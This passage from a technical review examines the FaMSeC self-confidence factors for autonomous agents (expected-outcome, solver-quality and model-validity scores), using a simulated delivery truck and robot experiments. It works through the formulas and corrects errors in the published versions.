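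This weakens the analogy with safety factors at the top of the scale. A truck that always arrives after nine steps and one that always arrives after three both score 1, although two extra steps of traffic would make the first miss the standard every time. The score reflects the size of the margin only if some of the simulated runs fail. An evaluator can work around this by raising $z^*$ and recalculating, which needs no new simulations. With $z^*$ at +300, the first truck scores −1 and the second still scores 1.

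*Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) presents a display that makes such comparisons easy. The prototype, for a rover on the moon, shows the whole distribution of total rewards with several possible minimums marked on it, next to a map of what the rover might do. A supervisor can see how a stricter or looser standard would change the reported confidence, and what kinds of journey lead to the different totals. This seems to deal with the ambiguity better than any adjustment to the formula, though it takes the supervisor more effort to read than a single number.

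### The ratio of probabilities and the name "Omega"

The agent can also separate the two tasks that score 0.5 by counting successes and failures regardless of their size. In the general form of the partial moments, the agent raises each distance from $z^*$ to a power $\alpha$ before averaging. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the average excess and shortfall, while $\alpha = 2$ gives large deviations much more weight, as in a variance. With $\alpha = 0$, every distance becomes 1, so the ratio is the probability of exceeding the minimum divided by the probability of falling below it. If no result lands exactly on the minimum and $k = 1$, the score is then twice the probability of success minus one. The task with a 90% chance of success scores 0.8, and the one with a 25% chance scores −0.5.

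Israelsen and colleagues prefer $\alpha = 1$ because the probabilities alone don't show how far the agent will exceed or miss the standard. They expect that users without technical training would struggle with powers of 2 and above. They keep $\alpha = 0$ for special cases, such as tasks that can only succeed or fail.

They also call the $\alpha = 0$ version the Omega ratio, which doesn't match the usual meaning of that name in finance. Con Keating and William Shadwick introduced Omega in 2002 as a ratio of two areas on a graph of the cumulative probability $F(z)$:

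$$\Omega(z^*) = \frac{\int_{z^*}^{\infty} [1 - F(z)]\,dz}{\int_{-\infty}^{z^*} F(z)\,dz}$$

Integration by parts shows that the upper area equals the average excess and the lower area equals the average shortfall, so Omega is the $\alpha = 1$ ratio. In the task with results of +25 or −5, $F(z)$ is 0.5 everywhere between those two values. The areas are therefore 12.5 and 2.5, and Omega is 5, while the ratio of probabilities is 1.

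The source that the 2025 article cites for the term also appears to use it in the financial sense. *Optimizing the Omega ratio using linear programming*, by Kapsos, Zymler and colleagues, describes Omega as a measure of a portfolio's upside and downside potential, and counting good and bad results would miss how large they are. The mislabelling doesn't affect $I_O$, but a programmer who used a finance package's Omega function to compute the probability version would get the wrong number.

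Criticism of Omega in finance also applies to the main FaMSeC ratio. Omega became popular as a substitute for the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's average return with its volatility. In *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*, Caporin, Costola and colleagues question whether Omega is a relevant measure of performance. Its dependence on the average is one reason for caution, since any task whose average result equals the minimum acceptable result has an Omega of exactly 1, whatever its risks.

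### What the truck's scores look like

For the delivery task, Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs and plotted a histogram of the total rewards. Under the nominal rewards, a truck that arrives after $n$ steps ends with $1000 - 100n$, and one that the gang catches after $n$ steps ends with $-1000 - 100n$. Arrivals and captures therefore tend to form two separate groups, each with a tail towards lower totals. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a bell curve can fit results like these poorly, since they may be lopsided or have several peaks. The partial moments don't assume a particular shape.

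The developers set $z^*$ to zero. Under the nominal rewards, the truck meets this threshold only if it arrives uncaught within ten steps. An arrival after exactly ten steps ends at zero and adds nothing to either partial moment, while a later arrival or any capture ends below zero and counts as a shortfall. The score therefore covers both of the dispatcher's demands, speed and safety, but the rewards determine how it weighs one against the other, so an arrival after 22 steps counts the same as a capture after two.

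Setting the minimum acceptable total reward at zero implies a deadline, whose length depends on the rewards. With the penalty of −1 per step that Israelsen and colleagues used in 2018, the deadline would be 1,000 steps. Some of the 2025 experiments on solver quality use a reward of +2000 for arrival and a penalty of −100 per step, which would allow 20 steps. An evaluator who accepts zero as the natural line between success and failure may therefore be accepting an unstated deadline.

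The developers also compared three road networks, each easier than the one before. According to Israelsen and Ahmed's 2022 summary, every simulated total on the first network was below zero, so the score was −1. The other two networks each produced totals on both sides of zero. On the second, the shortfall below zero outweighed the excess above it, so the score was negative. On the third, the excess was larger and the score was positive. The truck planned by value iteration in these tests, so the low scores reflected the difficulty of the roads. A solver that stops too early can also produce a score of −1 on a manageable network.

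The comparison confirms that the score changes in the right direction, but three chosen examples are a weak test. They don't show that the truck would succeed as often as its simulations predict. The developers later checked this using Brier scores, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

The score distinguishes between the two deliveries from the discussion of design margins. Both succeed 90% of the time, but when the truck gets through, the first finishes with +100 and the second with +700. If every capture comes after two steps, the first scores −0.14 and the second 0.68. If traffic then adds two steps to each successful journey, the scores fall to −1 and 0.58, so the original scores correctly indicated which delivery had room for delay.

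The negative score on the first network could easily mislead a dispatcher, however. The score is negative because the penalty for each capture is twelve times the reward for a successful delivery, and it doesn't mean that the truck will probably fail. A dispatcher who cares only about how often the doughnuts arrive would be wrong to cancel.

### Outcomes other than reward

Most supervisors would rather hear about late deliveries or damaged doughnuts than about total reward. The developers therefore created a version called generalized outcome assessment (GOA), which works with any outcomes the evaluator can rank.

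The evaluator divides the possible results into non-overlapping classes that cover every case and ranks them from worst to best. A class can combine several outcomes, such as "uncaught, on time, with fewer than ten doughnuts damaged", so the evaluator doesn't have to convert a damaged doughnut into reward points. One rank serves as the minimum acceptable result. The agent simulates its policy as before, counts how often each class occurs, and compares the probabilities above and below the minimum. The calculation is otherwise the same, with sums in place of integrals.

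Ranks show the order of outcomes but not the distance between them, so the score depends on how the evaluator divides outcomes into classes. For example, a truck might have a 0.1 probability of being caught, 0.2 of arriving late and 0.7 of arriving on time, with a late arrival as the minimum acceptable outcome. If the agent measures distance in ranks, the average excess is 0.7 and the average shortfall is 0.1, for a score of 0.75. If the evaluator then adds a class between "caught" and "late" for trucks that turn back with their cargo, which never happens in the simulations, a capture is two ranks below the minimum. The score falls to 0.56, even though the truck's simulated outcomes are the same.

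Israelsen and colleagues mention that an agent could also report a separate score for each outcome, such as one for punctuality and one for safety. This avoids ranking lateness against theft, but the separate scores don't show how often both failures happen on the same run. If the truck is late on 10% of runs and the gang catches it on 10%, the share of runs with at least one failure could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

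In 2022, Conlon and colleagues applied both the reward-based score and GOA to their simulated aircraft, and described GOA as more intuitive. The scores reflected uncertainty in the aircraft's learned model and in its planning. *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) used GOA on a mission with several targets and found that the score tracked changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered to the mission.

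Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested more directly whether the score is useful for decisions. They simulated a ground robot that had to carry cargo to one of three goals across a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and patches of dust made its movements less predictable. In one condition, it picked a goal at random. In another, it computed a GOA score for each goal at the start and went to the highest-scoring one. Over 100 attempts per condition, the robot that used the scores made significantly more deliveries. This robot acted on its own scores, whereas the 2025 article uses scores only for reporting. Its model was a copy of the simulated world, with the same rules of movement and the correct starting positions of all the obstacles, so the experiment shows that the score is useful when the model is right.

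In this work, GOA gives a value between 0 and 1, or a phrase from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". Both are easy to mistake for a probability. If an agent rescales $I_O$ to between 0 and 1, the task with a 90% chance of success and the one with a 25% chance both get 0.75. A supervisor who reads "likely" would badly overestimate the second task's chance of success.

### The cost of the simulations

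The computation needed for the score grows with the number of simulated runs times the maximum number of steps per run. For example, 10,000 runs of up to 50 steps need at most 500,000 simulated steps. This takes little computation if the policy is a finished table of actions that the agent can look up. But Monte Carlo tree search chooses each action when it reaches a state, so every simulated step may require its own search of perhaps a thousand further simulations.

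Using fewer runs saves time but makes rare disasters easy to miss. If the gang catches the truck on 1% of deliveries, a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no captures. In that case, the score is a perfect 1 if all the runs meet the standard. A batch of 10,000 runs would almost certainly include a capture at the same 1% risk, but would again have a 37% chance of containing none if the risk were one in 10,000. Israelsen and colleagues note that the agent needs more runs when outcomes vary a lot between situations.

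A score also goes out of date when conditions change. Repeating the whole calculation at every step would waste most of the effort, so Conlon and colleagues had their robot recompute its score only when it saw something its model had treated as very unlikely. In a test where obstacles moved without the robot's knowledge ten steps into the task, this version made significantly more deliveries than one that computed its scores only at the start. In a second test, the robot headed for a single goal, and its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished, whichever happened first. In a 2022 master's thesis, Jamison McGinley also explored saving effort by reusing and extending earlier simulated journeys.

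All these methods need a model that can predict whole deliveries. Some learning agents have no such model because they learn directly from experience which action to take. Israelsen and colleagues count this need for a model among the main limitations of their approach. They also expect that finding evaluators who know enough to set a sensible minimum would sometimes be a major undertaking.

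## How does an agent judge the quality of its own solver?

The natural way to judge a solver is to compare its policy with the optimal one, but the agents that most need a solver-quality score can't compute the optimal policy in the time available. On a small map, an engineer can run value iteration to find the optimal policy and see how far the truck's own policy falls short. A truck that could do the same would follow the optimal policy instead. Israelsen and colleagues therefore look for a weaker standard that an agent can use.

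The solver quality score is meant to reflect how well the agent does on a particular task with a particular solver. It should work across kinds of solver, so that an engineer can compare an exact method with tree search, and extend to tasks the agent has never faced, such as a delivery on a new road network. It should also account for the task's difficulty. On a tiny map with almost no randomness, even a crude search may find the best route, and it should then get a high score.

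### Comparing policies by the rewards they earn

One way to compare two solvers is by the value each one's policy assigns to each state, but this works only for states that both have valued. An MDP has only one optimal value for each state, so two good solvers should agree. Value iteration assigns a value to every state, while tree search values only the states that its simulations reach. Two solvers may also divide the map into states differently, leaving no shared states to compare.

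Another option is coverage, the share of all possible states and actions that a policy deals with. This measures thoroughness rather than quality. Value iteration stopped after two sweeps gives an action for every state, but many of those actions are bad. A well-tuned tree search can pick very good driving actions even though it leaves out most states.

The developers compare total rewards instead. The agent can simulate the truck many times under each policy, whatever solver produced it, and compare the two distributions of totals. This comparison ignores mistakes in situations that never arise in the simulations. It also treats two solvers as equal if they pick different roads that are equally safe and fast. The expected-outcome score needs the same kind of simulations, so the agent can use one batch of runs for both factors.

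Israelsen and colleagues expect these simulations to take less time than finding the policy. That is reasonable for value iteration but not for tree search, which has to run a new search at every simulated step.

A main reason for choosing total rewards was to allow comparisons between different kinds of solver, but nobody has tested such a comparison so far. Every experiment compares one tree search with another. The 2018 paper acknowledges this but doesn't consider it a limitation, because the score depends only on the two reward distributions.

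### A trusted solver and a model of its results

The developers use a better-resourced *trusted solver*, rather than the optimal policy, as the standard for judging the *candidate solver*, which is the one the truck will actually use. The trusted solver could be value iteration, or a deep tree search with many simulations. The developers point out that people can often judge their own limits without knowing the best possible way to do a job, as long as they have a high enough standard to compare themselves with.

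It is less clear how good the trusted solver has to be. The 2018 paper says that this solver is only a reference, which "may be optimal, or it may be abysmal", and that it is expected to do very badly on some tasks. A candidate solver that matches the reference on such a task also does very badly, so a match indicates quality only if the reference is good.

The trusted solver is too slow to run on the truck, and engineers can't run it in advance on every road network the truck might encounter. Israelsen and colleagues therefore use a *surrogate model* to estimate how well the trusted solver would do on a task it hasn't been run on. The idea comes from *empirical hardness models*, which Kevin Leyton-Brown and other computer scientists built to predict how long an algorithm will take on a particular problem. They measured the algorithm's running time on many examples, then fitted a statistical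 model that predicts the time from features such as the size of the problem. The surrogate model predicts rewards instead of running times.

Engineers prepare the surrogate before the truck is in service. They solve a set of training tasks with the trusted solver and simulate each resulting policy many times to get its distribution of total rewards. They then fit the surrogate, a model that predicts this distribution from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. When the truck gets a new delivery, it finds a policy with its own candidate solver and simulates that policy many times. The software compares the resulting distribution with the one the surrogate predicts for the trusted solver.

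### From two distributions to one score

The comparison has to measure how much two distributions differ. The developers use the Hellinger distance, $H$, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For two distributions $T$ and $C$ of the total reward $r$,

$$H^2(T,C) = 1 - \int \sqrt{T(r)\,C(r)}\;dr$$

They assume that a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ describe each distribution well enough, so they can treat both as bell curves. The integral then has an exact solution:

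$$H^2(T,C) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_t\sigma_c}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_c^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_c)^2}{4(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_c^2)}\right)$$

The subscripts $t$ and $c$ stand for the trusted and candidate solvers. The square root falls below 1 when the spreads differ, and the exponential falls below 1 when the means differ.

The distance alone doesn't show which solver is better, so the developers add a sign. It also doesn't show whether the difference matters. Two solvers whose totals always differ by a single point have a distance of 1 if each is consistent enough, even on a task where totals vary by thousands. The developers therefore divide the gap between the means by the range of rewards in the trusted solver's training data, from the lowest, $r_L$, to the highest, $r_H$. In the form that fits their published results, the comparison is

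$$M = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_c-\mu_t)\left(\frac{|\mu_c-\mu_t|}{r_H-r_L}\right)^{\kappa} H(T,C) \qquad\qquad I_S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}$$

Here sgn is +1 if the candidate has the higher mean and −1 if it has the lower one. The last step maps $M$ to a score between 0 and 2, where 1 means parity with the trusted solver, a score near 0 means that the candidate is much worse, and a score near 2 means that it is much better. The developers chose a different scale from the −1 to +1 of the expected-outcome score because they want people to read $I_S$ as a multiple of the trusted solver's competence. A supervisor who sees both scores needs to know this, since 0 is neutral for the expected-outcome score but the worst possible result for $I_S$.

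Suppose the trusted solver averages +500 on a network with a standard deviation of 300, the candidate averages +300 with a standard deviation of 400, and the training rewards span 4,000 points. The square root in the Hellinger formula is 0.98 and the exponential is 0.96, so $H^2$ is about 0.059 and $H$ is 0.24. The 200-point gap between the averages is 5% of the reward range. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $M$ is −0.054 and the score is 0.87, so the candidate is slightly worse than the trusted solver.

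The exponent $\kappa$ controls how strongly the size of the gap affects the result. With $\kappa = 1$, the same candidate would score 0.97, so 0.5 makes small gaps more visible. The developers chose 0.5 by trial because the results looked sensible. They suggested in 2018 that user studies could look for a better value.

An extreme example from the paper shows why the range matters. The trusted solver has a mean of 1 and the candidate a mean of 2, both with a variance of 0.00001, while rewards across the training tasks run from −1000 to +1000. The distributions barely overlap, so $H$ is practically 1. Without the range term, $M$ would be 1 and the score 1.99, as if the candidate were vastly better. With the term, the gap between the means is only 1/2,000 of the range, so $M$ is 0.022 and the score is 1.06.

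### Checking the printed formulas

The formulas above combine the sign from the 2018 paper with the absolute value from the 2025 article, because each printed version contains an error that would affect an implementation. The 2025 article defines the sign with the trusted mean minus the candidate mean. A better candidate would then get a negative $M$ and a score below 1, although the article interprets a score above 1 as a better candidate. In the example just given, the candidate would score 0.94 despite its higher mean. The 2018 paper subtracts in the correct order but omits the absolute value in the range term, so scoring a worse candidate would require the square root of a negative number.

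Both papers also divide $M$ by 5 in the last step, where the version above multiplies by 5. Multiplying produces the leveling off near the score's limits, at around $M = \pm 1$, that they attribute to dividing. At $M = 1$, multiplying gives 1.99, close to the upper limit of 2, while dividing gives $2/(1+e^{-0.2})$, which is only 1.10.

The published scores confirm that the developers multiplied $M$ by 5 instead of dividing it. Both papers include an artificial example in which the mean rewards of two imaginary solvers vary with a feature of the task, and they list the scores at four points for several reward ranges. At one point, the candidate has a lower mean and a larger spread than the trusted solver, and it scores 0.667 when the range is 5. All the means lie between about −0.2 and +0.2, so they differ by at most about 0.4. Even if the reward distributions did not overlap, $M$ could not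 be below −0.28, and dividing it by 5 would give a score of at least 0.97. Multiplying it by 5 gives 0.667 if the means differ by 0.12 and $H^2$ is 0.8, which are plausible values for that point. At another point, the candidate has the higher mean and its scores are all above 1, which also confirms the sign.

The 2025 article also makes a smaller slip by labeling $H^2$ as $H$ in its general definition of the Hellinger distance. A second small slip is that the two papers describe the effect of $\kappa$ in opposite ways. According to the 2018 paper, overlap matters more when the gap is small compared with the range, but according to the 2025 article, it matters more when the gap is large. The later description fits the extreme example better, because the small gap in that example has to outweigh the complete lack of overlap.

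### What the score leaves out

The formula multiplies by the gap between the means, so two solvers with equal means always get a score of exactly 1. It would therefore rate the policy that always earns +200 as equal to the risky one with the same average, even though the risky one loses the cargo on every fifth run. The expected-outcome score does distinguish between them, which is a good reason to read the two scores together.

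Spread can also affect the score in the wrong direction. Israelsen and colleagues say that extra variance lowered a weak candidate's score in one of their tests. This can happen to a candidate whose mean is slightly lower than the trusted solver's. But the Hellinger distance only measures difference, so if the candidate's mean is slightly higher, extra variance raises its score. Suppose the trusted solver averages +400 with a standard deviation of 100, and the training rewards again span 4,000 points:

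| Candidate's average | Score with a standard deviation of 100 | Score with a standard deviation of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| +360 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| +440 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

The truck in the last row gets a better score because it is less predictable, though few dispatchers would agree that it should. When the means are far apart, extra spread can worsen the score instead, because it makes the distributions overlap more.

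The bell curves are another simplification, since they can't represent the separate groups of totals for arrivals and captures. The developers also give a version of the Hellinger distance that compares two histograms directly. Histograms would show both groups, but the surrogate would have to predict a whole histogram rather than two numbers.

The choice of reward range affects the score even more. In the artificial example, the candidate that scores 0.667 with a range of 5 scores 0.002 with a range of 0.05, though neither solver has changed. The candidate goes from looking slightly weaker to looking useless. A range term is still useful because it keeps the score the same if the designers double every reward, but the lowest and highest rewards in a set of training runs are an unreliable basis for it.

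On the delivery task, the highest possible total is a little below the reward for arrival. The lowest has no natural limit, because the truck loses points with every step. The range therefore depends on how long the engineers let a simulation continue and on the single worst run in the data. In the earlier example with averages of +500 and +300, the candidate scored 0.87 with a range of 4,000. If one very long training run widened the range to 40,000, the same candidate would score 0.96. A range based on, for example, the middle 90% of the training rewards would be steadier.

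### Experiments with search depth

The simplest tests compare tree searches of different depths on two fixed road networks, one with 13 intersections and one with 45. They don't need a surrogate, because the developers simulated the trusted solver directly. In both networks, the truck receives +2000 for reaching the goal, −2000 for capture and −200 for each step on the road. When it chooses a road, it has a 70% chance of reaching the intended intersection and a 30% chance of ending up at a different neighbouring one.

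| Depth, 13 intersections | Score | Depth, 45 intersections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 13 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 19 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 22 | 0.91 |
| 9 (trusted) | 1.00 | 25 (trusted) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 28 | 1.08 |

On the small network, the score rises with depth and then levels off, so an engineer could save computing time by stopping at a depth of six. Similar depths matched the trusted solver there with 100 simulations per decision. On the larger network, searches of depth 7 and 10 score only 0.37 and 0.43, even with 1,000 simulations per decision. A dispatcher could easily miss this kind of change because the truck and its software seem the same as before, and only the map has grown.

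Surprisingly, the depth-1 search on the larger network scores 0.83 with almost no foresight, well above every search from depth 4 to depth 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that searches of middling depth look ahead just far enough to make the truck hesitate, so it loses points by loitering.

The rewards make this explanation plausible. If the goal is more than seven steps away, a search of depth seven can't find it, but it can find ways to dodge the gang. Seven steps of dodging lose at most 1,400 points and a capture loses 2,000, so dodging looks better each time the truck searches again. With a depth of one, the truck moves with little foresight and soon arrives or gets caught. A truck that the gang catches after five steps ends with −3000, while one that dodges for thirty steps and then delivers the doughnuts ends with −4000. The depth-one search earns more reward, so its score is correct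 by that standard. But a dispatcher who only wants the doughnuts to arrive might prefer one of the searches that scored 0.4.

The search of depth 28 scores 1.08, so it beats the trusted solver. The developers consider this useful because engineers can tell from a score above 1 that the reference isn't as good as they thought. They add that no candidate can score above 1 if the trusted policy is optimal, but that holds only if the comparison measures reward the same way the solver does. Solvers maximize discounted reward, and the simulated totals appear to be undiscounted, since the developers' plots extend to −17,500. With $\gamma = 0.90$, the value they used on the small network, dodging the gang forever has a discounted value of −2000, the same as an immediate capture, but its undiscounted total falls without limit. A policy can therefore be optimal for the solver and still do worse than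 another policy in the comparison.

### Predicting the trusted solver's results

Two further experiments use a surrogate, again on the small network. The trusted solver has a depth of 8, the candidates have depths of 3 and 1, and the penalty for each step is −100. In one, the developers varied the chance that the truck reaches its intended location. At 75%, the depth-3 search is slightly worse than the trusted solver and the depth-1 search is much worse. At 25%, the depth-3 search is slightly better and the depth-1 search only moderately worse. The smaller differences make sense because planning ahead achieves less when the truck usually ends up somewhere else.

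The other experiment also varied how much the search explores neglected actions. Engineers can use the surrogate's predictions for the trusted solver at design time. According to these predictions, the trusted solver does best when the truck nearly always moves as intended and the search explores a lot. Its results become volatile when the chance of moving as intended drops below 90%, and below 65% changing the amount of exploration may hardly help. Engineers who expect such conditions should adjust a different setting or try another kind of solver.

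At one of the settings examined, the depth-1 search scored slightly higher than the trusted solver, a depth-8 search. Either the depth-8 search really does badly there, or the surrogate underestimates it. Simulating the depth-8 search directly at that setting would show which.

The 2025 article gives conflicting accounts of this surrogate. Its main text describes a trusted solver of depth 8, but the appendix on training describes one of depth 3, chosen because it handled a wide variety of deliveries best with modest computing power. The most likely explanation is that the article covers two surrogates. The surrogate in the appendix takes only two inputs, the number of intersections and the chance of going the intended way, so it couldn't have produced a map that also varies with exploration. It also uses a penalty of −200 per step rather than −100. Its neural networks have two hidden layers,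 whereas the 2018 paper, which reports the same experiments as the main text, describes three.

A solver-quality score means little unless the report also names the reference solver. On the small network, a depth-3 search scored 0.78 against a depth-9 reference, but it would score 1 by definition if engineers made that same depth-3 search the reference.

For the surrogate described in the appendix, the developers generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections. They set aside 159 because the roads were too dense for people to read easily, or because the truck started too close to the goal or to the gang. That left 341, the number of training networks given in the main text. One small neural network predicts the trusted solver's average reward, and another predicts the spread. The 2025 article calls this spread the "standard error" in places, but the Hellinger formula needs the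 standard deviation. The standard error of an average over 1,000 runs is about 32 times smaller, and using it would make almost any two solvers look completely different.

Two inputs are very few for this job. The developers note that the distances from the truck and the gang to the goal, and the way the roads connect, probably matter too, but they left these out. The surrogate therefore makes the same prediction for every network with, say, 20 intersections and a 70% chance of going the intended way, whether the gang starts next to the only road to the shop or on the far side of town.

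As a result, a low score can reflect a hard task rather than a bad solver. Suppose the trusted solver averages +1000 on half of these similar-looking networks and −1000 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 500 in each case. The surrogate can at best predict an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1,120. A candidate that is an exact copy of the trusted solver should score 1 everywhere, but with a reward range of 4,000, it scores 0.43 on the hard networks and 1.57 on the easy ones. A dispatcher who sees 0.43 might wait for a better solver when the problem is the road network.

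This seems to have happened to some extent in the developers' data. According to the appendix, they used the trusted solver to calculate both scores for each random network. A perfect surrogate would have given a solver-quality score close to 1 every time, but the scores varied. These scores may still help predict which deliveries succeed, because they reflect how hard each network is, but that is not what solver quality is supposed to measure.

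The developers defend the surrogate by pointing out that its error was about the same on new networks as on those it had trained on. This shows that it hadn't simply memorized the data, but a model that predicted the same average for every network would also pass this test. The error stayed high and fell little during training, which the developers attribute mainly to the randomness of the deliveries. They argue that the candidate's rewards often differ from the trusted solver's by enough that such errors don't matter. This argument is most convincing for very bad candidates. For a candidate that performs about as well as the trusted solver, an error of a few hundred points in the predicted average could decide whether the score is above or below 1.

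A surrogate can also fail on tasks unlike those in its training data, such as a network with 45 intersections, which is outside the training range of 8 to 35. Israelsen and colleagues recommended in 2018 that the surrogate's predictions include a measure of their uncertainty, and in 2025 they suggested Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks for this. Both can give wider margins of error for tasks far from their training data. The truck could then report that it has no reliable standard for judging its solver on an unfamiliar network.

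## How can an agent check whether its model of the world is valid?

The expected-outcome and solver-quality scores both rely on the agent's own model, so an error in the model can make both misleadingly high. The model-validity factor should reveal such an error, but FaMSeC has no agreed formula for it. Israelsen and colleagues treat model validity as goodness of fit, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the data. They mention several families of tests that might suit it but don't choose one.

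The data are logs of earlier deliveries, which record the state, action and reward at every step. Israelsen and colleagues ask how probable it is that the agent's MDP generated those logs. Standard tests estimate a slightly different quantity, which is how often a correct model would produce logs that fit this badly or worse. If that would almost never happen, the model is probably wrong. If it would happen quite often, the model may be right, but so may many others.

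In principle, any part of the MDP could be wrong. Israelsen and colleagues point out that if the states, actions and rewards mean the same in the logs as in the model, only the transition probabilities need testing. The test doesn't require the optimal policy, because it checks where each action led, not whether the action was a good choice.

### Counting moves

In the developers' tests of search depth, the truck has a 70% chance of reaching the intersection it aims for. Suppose the logs contain 100 moves and only 50 succeeded. Pearson's chi-square test compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that the model predicts:

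$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{(50-70)^2}{70} + \frac{(50-30)^2}{30} \approx 19$$

When each move has two possible results, a correct model gives a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time and a value of 19 or more about once in 80,000 times, so the model is clearly wrong about these moves.

If the logs contain only ten moves and five succeeded, the statistic is about 1.9. A correct model would do at least this badly roughly one time in six, so the test is inconclusive. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%. If half the moves keep failing, the statistic passes 3.84 after 21 moves, or about four deliveries of six steps each, and the gang may have caught the truck by then.

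Very long logs cause the opposite problem. If 69% of 8,100 moves succeed, the model fails the test, though few dispatchers would care about an error of one percentage point. Israelsen and colleagues quote the statistician George Box and two co-authors, who argue that all models are wrong and that the useful question is whether a model is good enough for a particular application. A significance test doesn't measure that. An agent could come closer by rerunning its outcome simulations with the range of success rates that fit the logs, which is about 40% to 60% for 50 successes in 100 moves. If the expected-outcome score barely changes, the error is harmless for that delivery.

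The chi-square test above also pools all the moves, as if one success rate applied everywhere. Suppose moves succeed 90% of the time north of the river and 50% of the time south of it, and the logs contain 50 moves from each side. The total is 70 successes in 100, which exactly matches the model's predicted rate of 70%. Tested separately, each side gives a statistic of 9.5. But an engineer would need some reason to suspect the river before splitting the data there. Testing every case separately isn't practical, since even a modest road network has thousands of combinations of state and action.

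An agent can detect some errors with far less data. If its model allows the gang to cross only one intersection per step, a single sighting of the gang crossing two proves the model wrong, provided the sensor is working properly.

### The surprise index

The surprise index scores a single observation, so a truck can use it during a delivery. It is the total probability, according to the model, of all events no likelier than the one that happened. Suppose the model gives the truck a 0.7 chance of reaching the intended intersection, a 0.2 chance of ending up at another one and a 0.1 chance of getting stuck in traffic:

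| What happened | Events no likelier | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| Truck reached the intended intersection | All three | 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1 |
| Truck reached another intersection | The last two | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Truck got stuck | Only this one | 0.1 |

A low surprise index, despite the name, means a surprising event. In a paper from the 2015 AAAI symposium on self-confidence, Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel proposed an approximation of the index as a measure of confidence.

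Conlon and colleagues adopted the index for FaMSeC in their 2024 paper on event-triggered self-assessment. Their printed formula counts only events that are strictly less likely than the observed one, which would change the three scores to 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Getting stuck would then score 0, the lowest possible value, even though the model's predicted probability of it is one in ten for each move. This does not affect their robot's scores, because they describe its predicted position with a bell curve and add up the two tails beyond the observed value. If the predicted position is 4 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and the robot is actually at 5 metres, the index is about 0.05.

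They calculate the index for each variable on a list and take the lowest value as the model-quality score. A designer has to choose the variables, and a truck that monitored only its own position could easily miss a change in the gang's speed.

The robot checks its score every second and runs a new outcome assessment only when the score falls below a threshold. In simulation, each check took about 0.003 seconds and each new assessment about 46 seconds. The researchers then tested the score on a real wheeled robot, with 20 runs per condition. The score averaged 0.91 when the model included sandbags on the route, 0.60 when it left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the path.

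In a separate demonstration of ten runs, a box stopped the robot, which reported "very bad confidence". A supervisor drove the robot around the box. After a new assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route by itself. One of the researchers played the supervisor, so the demonstration is evidence that the parts work together, but not that the reports help ordinary users.

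The average of 0.91 for the accurate model is suspiciously high. If a bell curve matches the real spread of positions, the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Taking the lowest of several values can only reduce that average. The robot must therefore have stayed much closer to its predicted path than the model's uncertainty implied. In some simulations, the researchers set a minimum of 1 metre for the predicted spread, because an overconfident model might otherwise predict no variation. Such a minimum would explain the high average, and it also prevents many false alarms. But it shows a weakness of the index, because a vague model scores well. A model that predicted the robot could be anywhere in the building would score close to 1 nearly all the time.

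The index can also miss small, recurring errors. If the model gives each move a 70% chance of success and the true rate is 50%, a successful move scores 1 and a failed one scores 0.3. Neither score falls below a threshold of 0.05, although 100 such moves would produce the chi-square value of 19. Conlon and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the robot's position with a forecast made at the start of the run, so small delays add up.

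The score can also be low when events go better than predicted, such as when a road turns out to be faster. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that the score indicates when the robot's competence may have changed, but not how. The robot has to get that from a new outcome assessment, which will be better than the old one only if someone or something has corrected the model. In the demonstration, the robot's camera recognized a tag on the box, and the software added the obstacle to its model. If a truck saw the gang cross two intersections but kept the old speed limit in its model, its new forecast would also be bad.

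### Before the first delivery

All these tests need observations, and a truck has none before its first delivery on a new network. Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the model has the properties that safe and efficient planning requires. For example, formal verification might prove that the truck can reach the shop from every intersection with at least a given probability. This check could reveal that someone had entered the only bridge as a one-way street in the wrong direction.

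But this kind of proof applies only to the model, not the town. If the designers underestimated the gang's speed, the model would pass the check more easily than an accurate one, because escape would look easier. Israelsen and colleagues also note that formal methods scale poorly when a problem has a lot of randomness.

The paper's other suggestion is to measure the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers could drive the truck through a set of manoeuvres on a test track, repeat them in the simulator and compare the results. This still requires real data, but not from the new network. The method works for facts that stay the same from town to town, such as how often the truck misses a turn, but not for local ones, such as where a gang likes to wait.

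### Learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

A hand-written model contains numbers, such as the 70% success rate, that an engineer can compare with counts from the logs. Many agents instead plan with a complex simulator or a neural network trained on recorded data. These models can generate possible futures, but they may not give the probability of any particular one.

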